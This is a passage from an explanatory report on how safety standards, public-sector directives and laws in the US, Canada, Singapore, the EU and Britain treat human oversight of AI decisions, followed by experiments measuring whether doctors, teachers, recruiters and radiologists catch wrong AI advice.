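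In the second version, the software only recommends a dose and a nurse sets the pump. That could make it Redundant fault tolerant, with an index of 2, but the nurse alone is not enough, because the category also requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, such as a fixed dose limit in the pump and a separate breathing monitor. With those in place, the developer can skip the code analysis but must still do everything else, including the in-depth testing.

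The advisory version hardly fits the definition of Influential, though a developer might prefer that label because it would change the index to 3 and remove the analysis of design as well. Influential software "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap", but a nurse who sees a fatal recommendation has to reject it. The definition also refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible harm.

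Software that only displays information can have the same index as software that acts. If the screen warns of an overdose in progress and the nurse must stop the pump immediately, a missing warning could let the patient die, so the software is Semi-autonomous and its index is 1.

The matrix therefore applies the 2019 principle, but mostly by varying the analysis it requires. In-depth testing is compulsory at indices 1, 2 and 3, and the standard doesn't specify how many test cases to run. The extra task at index 1, analysing the code, reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on values learned from data. A developer could do all the work the matrix requires for an autonomous AI system and still know little more about it than about an advisory one.

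### Cars: how many drivers could cope

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, applies a similar idea to the driver. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

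If a fault could kill someone in a very common driving situation, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 sets the safety level by how many drivers could avoid the accident. The level is B if at least 99% could, C if between 90% and 99% could, and D if fewer than 90% could. The harder the hazard is to control, the more rigorous the development has to be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends using the car standard in military projects because MIL-STD-882E "provides little definition on specific risk-rated mitigation strategies".

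Because of those percentages, controllability is much closer to a catch rate than anything in the military matrix. Engineers can test it with drivers in a simulator or on a track. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would cope, they need 29 drivers who all succeed, and to show the same for 99%, they need 299. In practice, engineers often rely on expert judgement instead.

The ratings also assume the driver is fit to drive and paying attention. A driver feels sudden braking at once, but may not notice when an automated system fails to detect an obstacle, as in the 2016 Tesla crash. An engineer who used a controllability rating from ordinary driving for automated driving would overestimate the driver's chance of preventing such a crash.

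### Canada: the stakes decide who decides

The American matrix uses the degree of human control to help determine how much analysis the software needs, whereas the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses the stakes to determine the degree of human control. The directive covers federal decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests, such as those on benefits and permits. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from reversible and brief effects at level I to irreversible and perpetual ones at level IV.

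In the version published in 2023, systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points for human intervention. Systems at level II and above need peer review by at least one qualified expert, or at least two at level IV. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

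The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that only gives a score or a summary to an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the questionnaire by describing its system as advisory.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed describing people's role in more detail. At levels I and II, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At levels III and IV, they would also review its output "for accuracy and appropriateness". Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find problems. At least some of the revision has taken effect, because the current guidance on the questionnaire, updated in May 2026, refers to duties that appear in the proposal but not in the 2023 version, such as approving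 the assessment each time the department updates it. A record of overrides is useful, but it omits the errors that officers missed, so departments can't use it to calculate the share of errors that officers catch.

A high score for safeguards can also remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at level III, so an officer must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II, and the system may then decide alone. The safeguards concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.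 They may make the system better, but they don't show that it makes few enough mistakes to do without the officer.

The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, not knowing therefore makes the system look safer. Under the American standard, by contrast, someone has to formally accept missing work as a risk.

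### Singapore: from decisions to actions

The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework bases the degree of human oversight first on the probability and severity of harm. The options are human in the loop, human over the loop (a supervisor who can take control) and human out of the loop. Organisations should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible, so a high risk doesn't automatically mean that a person must approve every decision.

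In January 2026, Singapore published a separate framework for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. An agent that handles a customer's complaint might read an order, write an email and issue a refund, and these steps carry very different risks. One degree of oversight for all three steps would be too strict for reading the order or too lax for issuing the refund. The framework therefore recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve particular actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking that human oversight remains effective. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither specifies a catch rate.

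### Credit for reviewers nobody has measured

Suppose the advisory infusion software recommends a wrong dose in 200 of 10,000 cases. A nurse who catches 95% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 20% lets 160 through. Under the American matrix, the software falls in the same category with either nurse, and the developer does the same work. In Canada, a benefits officer satisfies the rule that a human must make the final decision, whether the officer overturns most wrong recommendations or signs recommendations unread. Manheim and Homewood use the phrase "a veneer of human oversight" for a person whose only job is to approve a predetermined decision.

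An example in an appendix to the military standard, which is guidance only, gives safeguards especially generous credit. A software defect that could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical accident counts as a Serious risk if one independent interlock or human action could still prevent the accident, as Medium if two could, and as Low if three could. An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action. Three reviewers who each catch half of the errors would let one error in eight through, even if their misses were independent. The real share would probably be higher, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases.

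One defence of these scales is that designers have to choose a category before the system exists, when there are no reviewers to measure. The US Department of Defense's standard also limits reliance on people. It ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with design changes and engineered devices above warnings, and procedures and training at the bottom. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, it advises against relying on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment alone. But the lack of data at the design stage is a reason to make the category provisional. Canada already requires departments to repeat the assessment before a system goes into use, which would be a good time to add a measured catch rate.

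The Department of the Air Force partly does this. Its rule puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a human action is one of the main safeguards against a hazard, engineers may not rate the accident as less likely than one in 100 to 999 operations, however good they believe the person to be. This prevents the most optimistic claims, but the range can be far too low for someone reviewing an AI system. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions led even very experienced radiologists to an error rate above 0.5, compared with the rule's maximum of 0.1.

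Engineers already have a stricter rule for software. A conference presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, quotes a Pentagon handbook on fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident. Engineers must assume that the software fails, by setting the probability of a software error to one, unless analysis supports a lower figure. Applied to people, the same rule would set the catch rate to zero until someone had measured it. In the infusion example, the hospital would then assume that the nurse catches no errors, and could move the software out of the Autonomous category only if the dose limit and the breathing monitor were enough to prevent an overdose without her.

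## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Two EU laws regulate human reviewers, but neither sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. The AI Act requires certain AI systems to have human reviewers and describes the abilities and support they need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions made without human involvement, so courts and regulators have to decide when a person's involvement counts.

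### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. A company therefore can't offer a reviewer as a substitute for good data or testing.

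Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Article 14 therefore calls for more oversight as risk or autonomy increases, whereas the 2019 principle calls for more testing when there is less oversight. If a system is both dangerous and too fast for anyone to supervise, Article 14 has no rule allowing extra testing to make up for the missing oversight, so a strict reading would keep the system off the market.

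The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, so that a radiologist knows what a 30% probability of a bleed means
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
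- stop it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is weak. A radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that warning radiologists about the bias changes what they do.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a watch list. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

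Because either person can reject the match, the second check raises both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. At the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured on difficult pairs of faces, two untrained people judging independently would both accept 4.4% of the false matches, compared with 21% for one person. But at least one of them would reject 56% of the true matches, compared with about a third for one person. In practice, the two people would tend to find the same pairs hard, so adding the second person would change both rates by less.

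EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or deportation.

### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CT tool, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties.

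| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer | Carries out the specified measures, organising its own staff and resources |
| Reviewers | Makes it possible for them to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Appoints people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| During use | Receives the deployer's reports of risks and serious incidents | Monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, and suspends it if it may present a risk |

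Neither the software company nor the hospital is clearly responsible for giving a radiologist enough time per scan. The software company may know how long a proper check takes, but the hospital controls the rota, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its resources. A hospital that gave trained radiologists full authority but only 12 seconds per scan might have failed to provide the "necessary support", but the article doesn't define that phrase.

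### From 2027 and 2028

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028.

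Many systems will have longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a CT tool in 2029 that is not subject to Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

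Orrick attributes the delay partly to trouble with technical standards. Companies can follow such standards to show that they comply, which would be especially useful for a requirement as open-ended as effective oversight. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament, which had to approve the change, rejected that condition, so the duties will start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late. National authorities can offer guidance in the meantime. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14, based on the 2024 text of the Act.

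### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan. It covers systems whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

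An organisation cannot escape these limits by having an employee sign off on everything the system decides. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". If a bank employee approves every refusal that a scoring model recommends, the refusals are still solely automated, and Article 22 still protects the customer.

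The EU Court of Justice widened the rule on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, but banks decide whether to lend. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

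To judge whether a bank's staff rely "strongly" on the score, comparing similar files with different scores would be more informative than measuring how often staff agree with it. If staff grant most loans to applicants with a high score and refuse most otherwise similar applicants with a low one, the score largely determines the decision. A high rate of agreement alone wouldn't settle the question, as with Utah's doctors.

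The data protection authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, but in October 2026 Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but not Article 22.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and on informing drivers. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. *Dutch regulator fines Uber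 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody reviewed the deactivations from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber has appealed. Because the case concerns decisions that no human reviewed, it gives little guidance on how thorough a review has to be.

### Britain: automation with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now generally make significant decisions automatically if it informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

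The UK GDPR's new wording treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more detail in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

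- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Designing the system doesn't count as reviewing its decisions, and occasional spot checks aren't enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a British service checked only 10% of prescription renewals, as Utah's plan eventually allows, the other 90% would be solely automated. Where those decisions significantly affected patients, the service would also need the patients' explicit consent or a legal ground based on substantial public interest, because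 it would be using health data.

The fourth criterion conflicts with one defence against automation bias, which is not telling reviewers that a model referred the case. The Department for Work and Pensions does this, so its staff can't apply any knowledge of the model's limitations. The department could reply that its staff decide each case on the evidence and the model only chooses which cases they examine. The ICO's criteria are better suited to a reviewer who checks a recommendation than to one who judges the case independently.

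The guidance may change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that a statutory code is also being prepared.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers the existing law inadequate. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee believes the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity,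 adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

The committee's standard is more demanding than the AI Act's requirement to remain aware of automation bias. The experienced radiologists misled by wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment would meet most of the ICO's criteria but probably not the committee's. But the committee's findings have no legal force, and the government's two months to respond have passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

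### California: only a clinician can refuse care

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a human decision in particular fields. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing treatment requests, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

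California's law is more precise than the European ones about who must decide and what they must consider. An insurer can let software approve a treatment, but only a clinician can refuse one. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it, and it saves clinicians' time for the cases in which a patient could lose care. But the law sets no minimum time for the review, and it may be hard to tell a clinician who studied the file from one who considered it briefly and then accepted the software's recommendation.

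California's privacy regulator has also adopted broader rules on automated decisions. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes in the explainer on automated decision-making.

### No threshold for effective oversight

None of these laws specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch, how many correct decisions they may wrongly overturn, or how many cases they may handle in an hour. The laws mostly regulate conditions that make good review possible, such as training, authority and information. In a 2022 review of 41 human oversight policies, which Crick cites, Green argues that such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. If so, a reviewer could have every qualification the law requires and still miss most of the errors.

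The British test is also weak because it considers whether a person influences the decision, not whether they improve it. The radiologist who turned the CT tool's 200 errors into 394 was trained, had full authority and changed many outcomes. That involvement could easily count as meaningful under the ICO's draft, but not under the EDPS's definition, because it made the decisions worse.

Legislators can reasonably argue against writing a single catch rate into law. A required catch rate of 50% would accept the same radiologist both in a hospital with a poor tool, where the review helps, and in one with a good tool, where it adds errors. It could also encourage reviewers to override too readily.

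A law could avoid this problem by requiring evidence that decisions cause less harm with the reviewer than without one. The organisation would then have to count both kinds of mistake and give more weight to the more harmful kind. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves room for such a requirement because it demands effective oversight without prescribing how to prove it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests that compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the hospital has trained its radiologists and given them authority to override, but only an experiment could show whether their oversight makes the reports more accurate.

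## Experiments on whether professionals catch wrong AI advice

The laws on human oversight require trained reviewers with the authority to disagree with an AI system. To test whether such people correct its mistakes, researchers have deliberately given wrong advice to doctors, teachers, recruiters and bank staff. The meaning of the results depends on the comparison. A doctor who follows bad advice may do worse than a doctor with good advice, worse than the AI alone, or worse than the same doctor would have done without AI. The last outcome is the most serious because the hospital would have been better off without the system.

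### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, with and without AI advice. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations of the biased model's advice did not significantly reduce the drop in accuracy.

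Doctors now often decide for themselves when to ask a chatbot, and some have been trained in its weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether such doctors still follow wrong advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three doctors scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

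Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group's advice contained errors in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

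Even that figure may overstate how well physicians resist wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers may have come from physicians who never saw the error. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that the physicians would have done better by themselves. In a follow-up trial, adding accuracy ratings and warning colours to the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

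### When a good system starts to fail

A reviewer may also have to notice when a system that used to work becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors.

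The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. Each participant then judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

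Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which scored 90%. The formula for residual error implies that they overrode between 9.5% of the AI's right answers, if they caught none of its errors, and 20.6%, if they caught all of them. In the last block, all the AI's answers were wrong, so participants' catch rate was the same as their accuracy, 58.3%. Random guessing would have caught about 50%.

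The same people therefore rejected correct advice while the system worked and accepted wrong advice when it failed. Telling them to be more suspicious might have helped in the last block but would probably have caused more errors in the first.

In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, so their oversight prevented some of its errors. But in all three blocks, their answers with the advice were less accurate than the unaided answers, which came from the half of participants who classified each recording before seeing the advice. Those unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. Making people decide first is a proposed remedy for automation bias, but it did not improve accuracy overall.

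Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed. Participants' ratings of trust in the AI fell by only about a tenth between the first block and the last. Those who decided first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

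The experiment left out much of what a doctor would normally know, such as symptoms and vital signs. The blocks also came in a fixed order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Nobody can separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the AI's errors. A real system would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

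Doctors can also learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 doctors that opportunity in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

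The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
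| "High sensitivity" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' choices about whom to treat limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug. But the average doctor also treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. Those two groups recovered at the same rate, and the doctors still rated the drug at 47.

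Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease. They did not tell the doctors how well the AI had been tested, and many may have assumed that it was reliable. That assumption would explain the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The task was also artificial, and the study relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors. The task tested whether one doctor could discover a fault in the whole system, which is harder than correcting a single output.

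### Errors in plain sight, and errors nobody could see

Doctors may miss an error because the case is difficult. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that difficulty by showing each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a checklist of which of its five answers were right, along with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for an exercise with four right answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for one with a single right answer, where the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

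When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if from an algorithm. With statistical controls, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. When the proposal was too lenient, the average distance was 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the algorithm label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

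A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers removed 54% of that error if they attributed it to a colleague and 47% if they attributed it to an algorithm. When the mark was too lenient, they removed less than about 40% under either label. The AI label therefore made correction somewhat worse, but teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a person had made it. Some may have had reasons to be generous to a weak student, since teachers commented that a mark should take into account illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances.

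Teachers seem to have treated harshness as a sign that the algorithm was competent. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The experiment gives this explanation some support, because teachers who thought the algorithm more able left more of the harsh error uncorrected. But they rated its ability only after marking, so the rating may partly justify a decision they had already made.

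In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), by contrast, participants had almost no way to see an error. They predicted how American school students had ranked in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers chose nearly identical recommendations from the two sources. Of the 292 participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and 108 had to accept it.

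Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendations. They adjusted the worst recommendations less often, changing 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones.

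This is partly because the participants had only the same nine facts about each student as the model. The model makes a large error when a student does much better or worse than those facts suggest, so its recommendation looks reasonable to anyone who has only the profile. The participants also received no feedback to learn from. Most were university students in Switzerland, and an experienced teacher who knew the students in the profiles might have done better.

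In their paper, Sele and Chugunova found no significant difference in how often participants adjusted the model's recommendations and those of another person. When participants did adjust a recommendation, they changed the model's by less. In their own summary on an Oxford law blog, however, Sele and Chugunova wrote that participants were less likely to adjust the model's recommendations.

### Recruiters with discriminatory advice

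A recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time may not notice that a system favours men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested what happens when recruiters know about this bias. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

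One group chose without AI. A second received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI about as much as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women instead of favouring them, and also against Italian applicants.

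However, the professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance did not protect applicants from discrimination, because the professionals were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than fair advice.

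The choices were simpler than real hiring because participants saw six characteristics of each applicant and could not interview anyone. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. They also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which suggests that some would not challenge discriminatory advice even if they recognised it.

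### Ignoring good advice

The recruiters lost money by rejecting useful advice, and the heart-sound participants lost accuracy the same way in the first block. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in detail with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

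The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But on average, its predictions did not make them more accurate, while the clinical history did. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other in the average.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with one's own judgement. In their model, a radiologist who makes only this mistake loses some of the benefit of the AI's prediction but still does better with it than without it.

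The second mistake can do actual harm. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow raises the estimate to 30%. The AI also gives 30%, only because of the same shadow. The AI has added no information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the two as independent counts the shadow twice. The first reading multiplied the odds of pneumonia by about 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. Multiplying by 3.9 again gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62%. In practice, automation neglect would make the shift smaller, but the estimate would still rise above 30%.

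Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This supports learning to defer, but it depends on how radiologists currently use the predictions. If they correctly combined the predictions with their own judgment, many more patients would benefit from having both.

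In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring describes an experiment in which fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone on statements where the AI was very confident. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a 95% probability that a statement was true, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, mostly underestimated the AI.

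Cardiologists looking for severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, were similarly reluctant to accept AI advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, none of the five consistently accepted the AI's recommendation, and accuracy generally improved more for those who accepted it more. Two improved significantly, but the average gain across all five was small and not statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

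Outside experiments where the AI's errors are known, it can be hard to tell whether doctors are thinking independently or just ignoring the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that compared the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They see this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content, though doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

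### The pooled results

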